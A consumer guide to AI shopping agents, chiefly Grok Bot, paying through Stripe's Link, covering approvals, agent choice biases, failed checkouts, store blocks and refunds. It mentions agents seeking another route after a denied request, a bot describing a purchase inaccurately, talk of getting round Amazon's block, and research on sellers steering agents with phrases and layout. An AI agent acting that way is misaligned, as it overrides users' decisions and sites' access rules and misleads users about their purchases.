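The Bot then enters the single-use card at checkout and places the order. At that point the bank authorizes the final price, which may be lower than the amount the user approved. If shipping costs $8 instead of $11, the user pays $128. Link doesn't say how quickly the bank releases the remaining $3.

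Many shops authorize the card when the customer orders but collect the payment, a step called capture, only when they confirm or ship the goods. A shop has seven days to capture a Link payment, and until it does, the purchase shows as pending. If the shop misses the deadline, the authorization lapses and the user pays nothing. A shop that ships a back-ordered pair of shoes after ten days, for example, may be unable to collect the money, and may cancel the order or ask for another card.

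Repeat charges pose a similar problem because the card works only once. In SpaceXAI's example, a Bot building a website can use Link to buy a domain name, but the registrar can't charge the same card for the renewal a year later. To keep the domain, the user has to give the registrar a reusable payment method or have the Bot make a new request in time.

The charge may appear on the user's bank statement as "LINK*" followed by the shop's name, or under the shop's name alone, depending on the type of payment. The Link app lists the completed purchase under "Activity", with a log of what the agent did.

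## Checking a purchase before approving it

Link warns users that when they approve a spend request, they are approving an amount of money, not a particular product. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 20 October, define a spend request as an amount in dollars or another currency. Under these terms, a purchase binds the user even if the agent misread the instruction or made something up, unless a technical failure on Stripe's side caused it.

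In the process Stripe sets out for developers, Link doesn't check the Bot's description against the shop's basket either, so the user has to.

### What to compare

A Bot normally asks for money once it has reached the checkout with the item in the basket. Before answering, the user can open the Agent Computer panel and look at the shop's own page.

| Check | What the Link request may show | What to look for at the shop |
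| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller and web address | A name and address, which the Bot supplies for a card purchase | The address in the browser, and the actual seller if the site is a marketplace |
| Item and variant | The Bot's description, perhaps with a product code, picture or link | Size, color, model, and whether the item is new or used |
| Quantity | An optional line item | The number of items and the pack size |
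| Total | The maximum amount, perhaps with shipping, tax, tips and fees listed separately | The final total, after tax and shipping |
| Subscription terms | Only what the Bot puts in its description | Renewal date, renewal price and how to cancel |
| Delivery and returns | Only what the Bot puts in its description | Delivery address and date, return deadline, and who pays to send it back |

A Grok Bot user will usually be approving a single-use card. For these payments, the Bot fills in the seller's name and web address itself, so the name on the screen is only as reliable as the Bot. With the two token methods, Link identifies the seller.

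The last two rows need the most care because Link's request form has no fields for a renewal date, a delivery date or a return deadline. A $1 trial that renews at $40 a month can therefore appear as a $1 purchase. The single-use card should block the second charge, but it doesn't cancel the subscription, and the seller may still expect to be paid. Stripe warns that disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved.

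Return terms matter because Stripe doesn't give refunds for unused subscriptions or changes of mind unless the law requires it. Buying through Link also sometimes means losing the benefits of the user's real card. Someone who relies on their card's extended warranty may prefer to buy a laptop another way.

The user can ask for most of this in the original instruction: "Before you ask Link for money, stop and show me the basket. Tell me the size, color, quantity, full total, renewal terms, delivery date and return deadline." xAI recommends setting such limits on purchases and advises users not to approve an action whose target or effect they can't identify. The Bot's answer can still be wrong, so the basket itself is better evidence than the Bot's summary.

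### A correct request for the wrong shoes

Suppose a user asks for trail shoes in size 10. The shop's page opens with size 9 selected, and the Bot's click on size 10 doesn't register. Every size costs $120, so with $11 for shipping, the total is $131 for either size.

The Bot then writes its description from the user's instruction instead of from the basket. The request lists the right shop and the right shoes, in size 10, and the figures add up. The user approves it, Link issues a card for $131, and the shop sends the size 9 shoes that were in the basket.

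Nothing in the request could have revealed the mistake. The amount would have revealed it only if the two sizes had different prices, and a product code would have helped only if the Bot had copied it from the basket. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with approving what AI agents do, since the action a person is reviewing may not contain the information they need to judge it.

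If the basket is wrong, the user should deny the request and tell the Bot to correct the basket or stop. Agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests. A Bot that can also use a saved card might then try to pay with it.

A well-written description can also make a doubtful choice look sensible. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. When an AI assistant actively argued for sponsored eBooks, which the researchers had picked at random, people chose them substantially more often than when the books were only placed prominently in search results. The persuaded buyers were not significantly less likely to keep the book when offered $1 instead, so the experiments don't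 show that they regretted their choice. The assistant in the experiments was also instructed to sell, and there is no sign that Grok Bot is. But a Grok Bot user is in a similar position, because they read a case for the product written by the agent that chose it.

### How AI agents choose between products

Comparing the request with the basket shows whether the Bot is buying what it said it would, but not whether it chose well, because the approval screen doesn't show the products it rejected. If the instruction was "buy me some good headphones", the store may have had a better pair at a lower price.

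*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested how 28 AI models from eight providers choose hotels. The models made 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels, and Kireyev repeated every choice with the options in a different order. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. A booking site could control what those models buy by rearranging its list.

The more capable models chose mainly on price and quality, but they differed in how much they would pay for quality. For a room at about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay roughly $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review score. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay $500 more. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms booked ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. The dollar values depend on how the test presents the options, but the ranking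 of the models was stable.

Sellers can also influence a model's choice with a single sales phrase. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales phrase to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six phrases each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time when the prices were equal. The price increase needed to offset each phrase ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $26 on a $120 product.

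Some of this is reasonable, because if 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is useful evidence for a buyer. But one of the largest effects came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing. Most of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o. Most of the phrases had little effect on a newer model called Jev, which outputs the probability of each choice instead of text, but the strongest bestseller claims still changed its choices.

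Earlier experiments found larger effects from the layout of the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the labels, prices, ratings and review counts, creating 500 versions for each of eight kinds of product. All three models tested this way chose products in the top row more often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

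Labels and ratings mattered too. The table shows what happened to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose products the shop recommended, though the researchers had assigned those recommendations at random. A seller can still benefit from an ad that puts its product in the top row.

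Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested a simulated market in which businesses send offers to a customer's agent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time under some conditions. Even in the best case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. Grok Bot mostly browses shops instead of waiting for offers, but it could make a similar mistake by settling for the first acceptable product it finds.

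None of these figures can predict what a particular Bot will do. Kireyev's eight providers don't include SpaceXAI, and all these tests used simplified choices instead of live shops. Results also go out of date quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top.

Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest how to write a better instruction. The newest models they tested almost never broke an explicit rule about budget, color or brand. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped, but adding an instruction to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. "Find the cheapest over-ear headphones with at least 4.5 stars and 500 reviews" therefore leaves the Bot less to decide than "find good headphones". Asking for the two runners-up, with their prices, lets the user see some of what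 the approval screen leaves out.

### Whether people read approval prompts

This checking takes effort, and people tend to stop doing it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reviews research on older software, which found that few users pay attention to the permissions an app requests at installation. People also accept consent dialogs by habit when they look like familiar boilerplate.

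The same thing happens with AI agents. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust in the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Some reports involved both problems. Some of the users who let the agent act without asking had turned off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

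Shoppers may keep reading approval requests for longer than programmers do. Someone who buys three things a week through Grok Bot sees three Link requests, each with a price, and people probably check a price more carefully than a line of code. None of these studies observed people approving an AI agent's purchases, so how quickly shoppers stop reading the requests is unknown.

Link's biometric check prevents the Bot from approving its own request, but a user can still scan a fingerprint without reading anything. Grok Bot may add to approval fatigue by showing its own approval card for the same purchase. A user who reads the first prompt carefully may skim the second, which is the one that releases the money.

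Users can reduce the number of prompts by pressing "Always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates this as the worst of the common methods for long-term security, because every click adds to what the agent may do without asking. If the user doesn't answer a prompt from a scheduled routine within about ten minutes, the action doesn't run, but the expired prompt may include an option to allow it automatically in future. Such a rule can't approve a Link request, but it could make it easier for a Bot to buy with a card saved at a shop.

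A second AI model can also decide whether to approve a purchase. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that an AI reviewer was often the only alternative to repeated permission prompts, and that users might have little or no control over it. Grok Bot's Auto Review is such a reviewer, though users can make it stricter by adding "Ask first" rules.

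Making approval slightly harder can help people stay attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding this friction deliberately, along with monitoring that flags low-quality approvals. Link could, for example, flag an approval that came one second after the request. Until it does, users can set their own rule, such as opening the basket before approving anything over $50.

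### Approving each purchase or a budget

By December 2026, Link offered users the option of approving a budget in advance and letting the agent spend within it, instead of approving each purchase. The page that describes this option also lists Grok Bot among the agents that work with Link. According to Link's FAQ, however, each purchase still requires biometric approval.

Budgets probably exist but are not yet available everywhere. In April, Stripe said it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Its October terms seem to allow this, because they say users must review each request "to the extent required" and "may" have to approve it with a passkey. But Stripe's developer guide only describes users approving each purchase, and it has no budget setting.

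When SpaceXAI introduced Link purchases for Grok Bot, the user had to approve each charge, and neither company has announced budgets for Grok Bot since. Users should therefore expect an approval request for every purchase and shouldn't count on a budget to cover one made overnight.

Link's existing spending limits cap how much an agent can request, but they are not budgets, because the user still has to approve each request. An earlier version of Stripe's *Link CLI*, the tool agents use to call Link, capped a single request at $500, but the user had to approve even a $5 request.

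Most rival services, including Meta's Muse, also ask the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for US subscribers to its Pro plan, who must authorize each purchase and complete a security check, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). PayBox is an exception because its "Autonomous" mode lets the AI spend within limits the user has set.

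The main argument for approving each purchase is that the user can catch a mistake before paying for it. With only a budget, the Bot could order the wrong size, pay too much for a bestseller or start a subscription, and the user might not find out until the parcel or the bank statement arrived. Shlomit Wagman sums up the objection to relying on a budget in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026): "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A budget limits the total loss, but a $200 budget still allows ten bad purchases of $20 each.

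Circumstances can also change after the user sets the budget. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's finding that a permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, a user might approve $200 a month for household supplies and then go away for three weeks while the Bot keeps ordering milk.

A budget could help because approving each purchase protects users only if they read the requests. Someone who approves 20 nearly identical requests for printer paper and coffee will probably stop reading them, and may then approve an unusual one too. If a budget covered the routine orders, the few remaining requests would stand out. The Bot could also buy something within the budget while the user was asleep, instead of waiting for an approval that might come too late.

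The value of checking an order depends mostly on its price. Suppose a Bot gets one order in 20 wrong, and a user who checks catches half of the mistakes. If the user would lose the full price of a wrong order, checking saves about 63 cents on average for a $25 order and $12.50 for a $500 order. These figures are invented, and users can return most wrong orders, but the same reasoning supports giving the Bot a small budget for cheap repeat purchases and individually approving any purchase that is expensive, new or hard to return.

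If Link offers a budget for Grok Bot, the user should find out how long it lasts, whether it renews, which shops and products it covers, and how to cancel it. Link's public description gives none of these details. Without a budget, a user can reduce the number of approval requests by having the Bot buy several things from one shop in a single order. A spend request can list more than one item, so six household products may need only one approval, though the user still has to check all six.

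## When a store blocks the bot or the checkout fails

The store's security checks, the user's bank or Link itself can still stop a purchase after the user approves it. Link warns that approval doesn't guarantee that the agent received the card details, or that the store received a payment or created an order.

### Looking for an order before approving again

Some failures leave it unclear whether the store accepted the order. In one of Stripe's examples, a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from software) appears just after the agent clicks "Pay now". A page can also freeze at that point. The Bot may then report a failure even though the store has accepted the order.

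Suppose this happens with the $131 running shoes, and the Bot sends Link a new request. The first single-use card can't pay twice, but approving the new request produces a second card. If the first order did go through and the Bot checks out again with the second card, the user will have bought two pairs for $262.

Before approving another request for the same purchase, the user should:

1. Look for the purchase under "Activity" in Link.
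2. Check the order history on the store's site, or search their email for a confirmation if the Bot checked out as a guest.
3. Tell the Bot to stop if the order exists.
4. Contact Link Support if there is no order or the first request is still active.

Contacting support isn't always necessary. If Link has given a clear reason for the failure, such as a declined card, Stripe's developer guide tells the agent to send a new request once the user has fixed the problem. Link's more cautious advice is for cases where nobody knows what happened to the payment.

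Link places a hold as soon as the user approves a purchase, so a pending amount on the user's bank account doesn't show whether the purchase went through. The user can ask the store whether it has an order or a payment. If the store confirms that it has neither, Link Support can use that confirmation to review the payment.

### Common failures and what to do

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to do |
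| --- | --- | --- |
| The Bot stops at a puzzle or a "prove you are human" page | CAPTCHA | Take control in the Agent Computer panel and solve it |
| The store shows an error or won't load | Bot detection, or a fault at the store | Try another store, or buy without the Bot |
| The store demands an account | Login wall | Take control and sign in, or tell the Bot to use guest checkout |
| Link asks for an extra bank check | 3D Secure | Complete the check, and the same request continues |
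| Link asks for another payment method | Declined card | Choose another card and approve a new request |
| The total is higher than the approved amount | Tax, shipping or a price change | Check the new total before approving it |
| The Bot reports an error and no request appears in Link | Link didn't create the request | Wait a few minutes, then try once more |
| The request has expired | The user or the Bot took too long | Check for an order, then ask for a new request |
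| The Bot can't send a new request | An earlier one is still active | Cancel the earlier request, or contact Link Support |

If the user doesn't finish the 3D Secure check, the Bot has to send another request.

Stripe tells agents not to cancel a request that needs replacing, because it will expire on its own. But Link says an active request can block a new one, so it makes sense to cancel the old request only if the new one doesn't go through. Repeated attempts can create duplicate or stuck requests.

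When a payment fails, Stripe gives the agent an error code and, if the bank refused the payment, the bank's decline code. The user can ask the Bot for these codes before calling the bank. Link Support will want the exact error message, along with the agent's name, the store, the amount and the approximate time. The user should never send support the full card number.

Banks sometimes decline a card because an agent is using it. JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by AI agents that have been given a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. If a Chase customer sends Grok Bot a photo of their card, the bank may decline the purchase even if they have enough credit. Connecting Link may solve the problem, because agents'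 purchases go through on Stripe's virtual cards.

### How a store recognizes an agent

Websites may block agents for security, mistake them for scrapers (programs that copy a site's content in bulk) or shut them out on purpose (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). The user may see the same error page in all three cases.

The simplest way to spot a bot is by its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to every site to identify itself. An agent's developer can name the agent there or make it look like an ordinary copy of Chrome. Because the string is easy to fake, stores also use firewalls, limits on how many pages a visitor can request, and scripts that look for automated behavior.

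These defenses can catch agents that a store wants to admit. Meta's Muse has run into human-verification prompts even at Walmart, a Meta partner, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Similarly, a store that accepts Link payments may still block the bot's browser.

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity with a digital signature. The agent's operator signs each web request with a secret key, and the store checks the signature against a matching public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes this as a way for sites to decide which bots to welcome without guessing.

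Link CLI, Stripe's tool for agents, signs its requests this way. But Grok Bot opens store pages in its own browser, so Link's signature doesn't necessarily identify the Bot to the store. A signature also makes an agent easier to block, because a store that doesn't want agents can recognize it immediately.

A store may also want to know which customer is behind an agent, because blocking a popular agent over one user's fraud also blocks its other users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now act against one account through a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the user. Cloudflare has also announced anonymous tokens with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a customer can issue a token, which the customer's agent can show to other sites as evidence that a real person is behind the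 agent.

Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are developing a separate open standard for communication between agents and businesses. Until stores adopt something like it, a Grok Bot user can get past some obstacles by briefly taking control, but will need to shop elsewhere if a store refuses agents.

### Why card companies are uneasy

A single-use card helps only once the Bot has reached a checkout form built for people. The Bot can then enter the card's details, and the store processes the payment like any other card payment.

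In October, Yang reported in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe had taken a leading position in how agents pay, and that the big card companies were uneasy about how it handles many of these purchases.

Stripe's virtual cards are probably the main reason. Visa and Mastercard have spent more than a year promoting their own schemes for agent purchases, and a virtual card lets an agent shop without either one. The networks may still get the sale, since the sample card in Stripe's guide is a Visa, but they may lose influence over how agents identify themselves and who keeps the customer relationship.

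Merchants complain that Stripe's virtual cards count as commercial cards, which cost more to accept, according to PYMNTS. If the difference were one percentage point, an invented figure, the store would pay an extra $1.31 on the running shoes. That is small for one order, but a store with thin margins might decide that customers who buy through agents aren't worth the cost, or raise its prices.

Stripe can reply that without the virtual card there would often be no sale, because most stores haven't adopted a payment method designed for agents. The card makes most sense as a temporary solution, and Stripe now recommends a pay token at checkouts that support one.

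### Amazon's block on Grok Bot

In October 2026, several news outlets reported, based on posts by X users, that Amazon was blocking Grok Bot. On 11 October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported one user's claim that Amazon had started blocking Grok. 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese article on Amazon's treatment of agents, describes a screenshot that another user posted on 15 October. In the screenshot, Amazon warned that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the terms the user had accepted. The user's Bot could then no longer open the site.

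The block is probably real. Musk treated it as real in his replies, and it fits Amazon's behavior toward other companies' agents. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Muse and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. The posts don't show whether the block affects every Grok Bot user.

When Amazon blocked Muse, it said that third-party shopping apps should operate openly and respect a service's decision about whether to take part, according to 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Amazon also complained that Meta hadn't notified it and that Muse put customer data at risk. The same concerns could apply to Grok Bot, which works inside users' signed-in accounts. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it has sold its own AI agents since 2025.

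Musk first replied that Grok would find another way to complete purchases, and pointed to his order from LEGO's own site. He later advised users to send their Bots to other stores, where they might find lower prices. When a user proposed a new shopping platform called X Shop, Musk wrote that his companies could consider starting an Amazon competitor, according to Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026). 财联社 said the remark might hint at a real plan or just be a taunt.

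Musk's advice to shop elsewhere works for products that many stores sell, such as running shoes, but not for something sold only on Amazon or for a Prime delivery the user has already paid for. In those cases, the user can have the Bot compare products elsewhere and then place the Amazon order themselves. Letting the Bot keep trying after a warning could put the user's Amazon account at risk, because the user agreed to the terms.

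Other companies besides Amazon also restrict agents. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a report in The Verge that Delta was stopping agents from booking tickets and that Yelp allowed only agents that paid for its data. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were blocking agents from customer accounts. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

Neely suggests that such blocks could be a bargaining position, since Yelp has in effect named a price. They could also be the start of a lasting split between sites that accept agents and sites that don't. But Meta argues that a store that turns away an agent also turns away the customer using it, and Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sees Amazon's ban as a rare opportunity for its competitors.

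### Where Amazon's case against Perplexity stands

Amazon has also tried to keep agents out through the courts. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It complained that Perplexity didn't use a user-agent string that would identify the assistant and let Amazon block it.

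A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, an order meant to apply while the case continues. The courts put the order on hold during Perplexity's appeal. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction.

The decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

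The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method and that it created security risks. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon has lost its injunction, but its lawsuit continues because the ruling sent it back to the district court.

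The ruling gives Grok Bot users little reassurance. Their Bots' browser runs on a cloud computer that the company provides, and that computer communicates directly with Amazon. Amazon could therefore argue that the company is accessing Amazon's site. The company could answer that the user still chose the task and owns the account. Smith expressly left open what would happen on different facts.

Even if Perplexity won completely under the hacking laws, Amazon wouldn't have to serve agents. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which the warning to the Grok Bot user cited.

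### How much agents buy, and how often they fail

Link powered about 200 agents by mid-October 2026, up from about 70 in September, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. Grok Bot was one of them. Dan Hill, who runs Link at Stripe, called the volume of the agents' purchases "very material". Hill has an interest in saying so, and agents remain a small part of a service with 300 million users. The number of agents is also a poor measure of the number of purchases, because one popular agent can make more purchases than a hundred obscure ones.

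Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was more cautious in September, when he described people adopting AI to shop before they use it to pay (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). His account and Hill's can both be true, because payments by agents can grow quickly from a low base and still be rare.

After each purchase attempt, an agent can tell Stripe whether it succeeded, was blocked or gave up, and list the steps it took. Stripe uses these reports to find checkouts where agents fail. Because reporting is optional, a success rate calculated from the reports could be too high if agents report failures less often than successes.

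Grok Bot's success rate would also depend heavily on the store. Zecchini (2026) tested browser agents in general and argues in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that they do better on websites built to accessibility standards, which require, for example, correct button labels for people who use screen readers. A Bot that repeatedly clicks the wrong button at one store may have no trouble at another.

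Zecchini began the tests in November 2025 and saw agents' behavior change considerably as the models improved. A task that failed in December could succeed by the following September, but a new model could also fail in a different way. A store where Grok Bot once got stuck may be worth another try after an update, preferably with something cheap and easy to return.

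## Who pays when the bot buys the wrong thing

If Grok Bot buys the wrong item without exceeding the amount the user approved, the user will probably bear any cost that the shop doesn't refund. The user has a better chance of getting the money back if the seller charges too much, the goods never arrive or someone else causes the charge. For a purchase through Link, the four cases look like this:

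| Problem | Whom to contact | Evidence to keep | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong item, within the approved amount | The shop for a return, then Grok Bot's support | The instruction in the chat, the Link request, the order confirmation | The user, unless the shop takes the item back |
| Charge above the approved amount | Link Support | The approved request and the bank statement | Link or the shop |
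| Goods never arrive | The shop, then Link if the shop hasn't replied after 48 hours | The order confirmation, delivery address, tracking and messages to the shop | The shop, if the address was right |
| Charge caused by someone else | The card issuer or bank, and Link Support | The statement and the list of approvals in Link | Usually the bank, the shop or Link |

As soon as the Bot finishes a purchase, the user should ask it for the order number and the email address it used. Link doesn't have the order details, and the Bot may have given the shop a different email address from the one on the user's Link account, so the confirmation may go to an inbox the user rarely opens.

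### A $90 keyboard instead of an $80 one

Suppose a user asks for a particular keyboard that costs $80 and approves a maximum of $100 in Link. The Bot buys a similar keyboard for $90. (All these prices include tax and shipping.)

The charge is within the limit, so Link has no overcharge to correct. Link also refuses to review refund requests when an agent picks a different product, seller or option from the one the user intended. It tells users to contact the agent's platform instead, which here means contacting Grok Bot's support.

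The quickest remedy is usually a return. The shop sent what the Bot ordered, so its normal return policy applies, including any fees. If it deducts a 10% restocking fee from the $90 price, it refunds $81. If the user also pays $7 for postage, the mistake costs them $16. If they then buy the right keyboard for $80, they will have spent $96 in total.

Keeping the $90 keyboard may make more sense. It costs $10 more than the user planned, and returning it is worthwhile only if the user values it at less than $74.

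Before paying any return costs, the user should compare the parcel with the order confirmation. If the confirmation lists the $80 keyboard and the shop sent a different one, the shop made the mistake and should pay to fix it.

A shop may send the refund to the single-use card, and Link then has to return the money to the user's real card or bank account. Link advises users to keep the shop's confirmation of the refund, with the date, amount and reference number, in case the money doesn't arrive.

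The user can ask Grok Bot's support to pay the remaining $16, but the reply may come from a Bot. SpaceXSI (2026) reported in September that it had rebuilt its support operation around Grok Bot and had hired nobody to handle a 175% rise in support requests. A user with a claim for money may want to ask for a person.

### What Link's purchase insurance covers

Some purchases through Link come with free insurance for US residents. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) took effect on 8 September, but the insurance already existed, since the terms also deal with purchases made before 12 June. They include separate cover for Meta's agent Muse, which began using Link in September.

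Link's *What’s covered with protections?* lists these maximum amounts per claim:

| Protection | Other eligible Link purchases | Purchases through Muse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | $500 |
| No-fee returns | $250 | $250 |
| Price protection | $500 | $500 |
| Refund guarantee | None | $1,000 |

Stripe doesn't mention Grok Bot in these terms. A Grok Bot purchase paid for with Link might qualify for the ordinary cover, depending partly on the shop and the product. According to Link's *How do I know if my purchase is protected?*, the user gets an email if a purchase qualifies, and can also check by selecting the purchase under "Activity". If the keyboard came with no-fee returns, the insurance might pay some or all of the $16.

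The refund guarantee would probably help more with an unwanted purchase, but Grok Bot users don't have it. Muse users do, but it has large gaps. According to Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*, it doesn't cover used or personalized goods, perishables, software, tickets, or the cost of shipping and tax.

Insurance companies provide the cover, and a separate firm, Cover Genius, handles the claims. If an insurer refuses to pay, Stripe owes the user nothing. Deleting a Link account ends the cover, except for claims the user has already started. A user who is annoyed by a bad purchase can keep the cover by disconnecting the Bot and leaving the account open.

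### A charge above the approved amount

A shop shouldn't be able to charge a single-use card more than the approved amount, so a higher charge suggests something went wrong in Link's system. The user should contact Link Support. Stripe's exception for its own technical failures may apply.

It helps to wait until the charge is final. In the keyboard example, the bank may briefly show both the $100 hold and the $90 purchase, which can look like two payments.

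Link's $100 limit also wouldn't stop a shop from charging $95 when its checkout page showed $90. The user can show the shop its own order confirmation, then ask the bank or card issuer to correct the amount. US law treats a charge for the wrong amount as an error that the bank or issuer has to investigate.

If the Bot pays with a saved card or a card photo, Link isn't involved. If the Bot then ignores an $80 price cap in the chat and orders a $90 keyboard, the shop has still charged the right price for what the Bot ordered.

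### Claiming from Link before the deadlines

Link may give a refund for a duplicate charge, a fraudulent or unauthorized charge, a charge made after the user disconnected the agent, or one that went through without biometric approval. The user has to ask the shop for a refund first, and then apply to Link within 120 days of the purchase. Link asks for a clear reason and any receipts or screenshots of the chat with the agent, and it aims to reply within five business days. It pays at most $500 per purchase.

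Link won't review a purchase that the user has already disputed with their bank, so a user who wants to try both has to go to Link first. Waiting for Link can be risky, though, because for many errors federal law gives the user only 60 days from the statement on which the charge first appears to notify the bank or card issuer, about half the time Link allows. A user can try the shop and Link in the first two weeks and still have time to go to the bank.

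A user may do better to go to the bank before Link over a large charge they never authorized. If a thief ran up $700, Link would refund at most $500. A credit card issuer that accepts the claim must cover at least $650, because the law limits the cardholder's share to $50.

### Goods that never arrive

The shop is responsible for delivery, whether a person or a Bot placed the order. If the shop doesn't answer within 48 hours, Link says it will review the case, although non-delivery isn't on Link's list of reasons for a refund.

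The user should first check the address on the order. If the Bot chose an old address and the parcel went there, the shop did what the Bot asked, so the user probably bears the loss, as they do when the Bot picks the wrong product.

Credit cards give better protection than debit cards here. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule that covers credit cards, a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed is a "billing error". If the user sends written notice in time, the issuer must investigate, and the user can withhold the disputed amount while it does. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank accounts, has no similar rule for missing goods, so a debit card user depends on the dispute rules of the card network and the bank.

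Paying through Link may complicate a dispute. When Stripe creates a separate payment method for a purchase, it treats the charge to the user's real card as repayment for buying the goods on the user's behalf. If a keyboard never arrives, the card issuer may therefore see a charge from Stripe, and Stripe could reply that it met its obligation by paying the shop. Link tells users they can still dispute a purchase through their bank, but it is unclear how issuers will treat these charges.

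On the statement, the charge may appear under "LNKAGNT*" instead of "LINK*", according to Stripe's terms.

### A charge caused by someone else

If a thief uses a user's card number, the law mostly protects the user, and it makes little difference that the user once gave the number to a Bot. The user should call the card issuer immediately, because a delay can increase the loss on a debit card.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank account (Regulation E) |
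| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of "unauthorized" | Someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" used the card, and the cardholder didn't benefit | Someone without actual authority started the transfer, and the account holder didn't benefit |
| Main exception | The user gave the person authority, or appeared to | The user gave the person the card or code and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting it from them |
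| Most the user can lose | $50 | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering it, then up to $500, and possibly more if they leave a charge unreported for over 60 days after the statement |

Many card issuers waive even the $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorized if someone makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained from the account holder by fraud. The bureau also applies Regulation E to payments made through a company that doesn't hold the user's account, so paying by debit card through a wallet doesn't by itself remove the protection.

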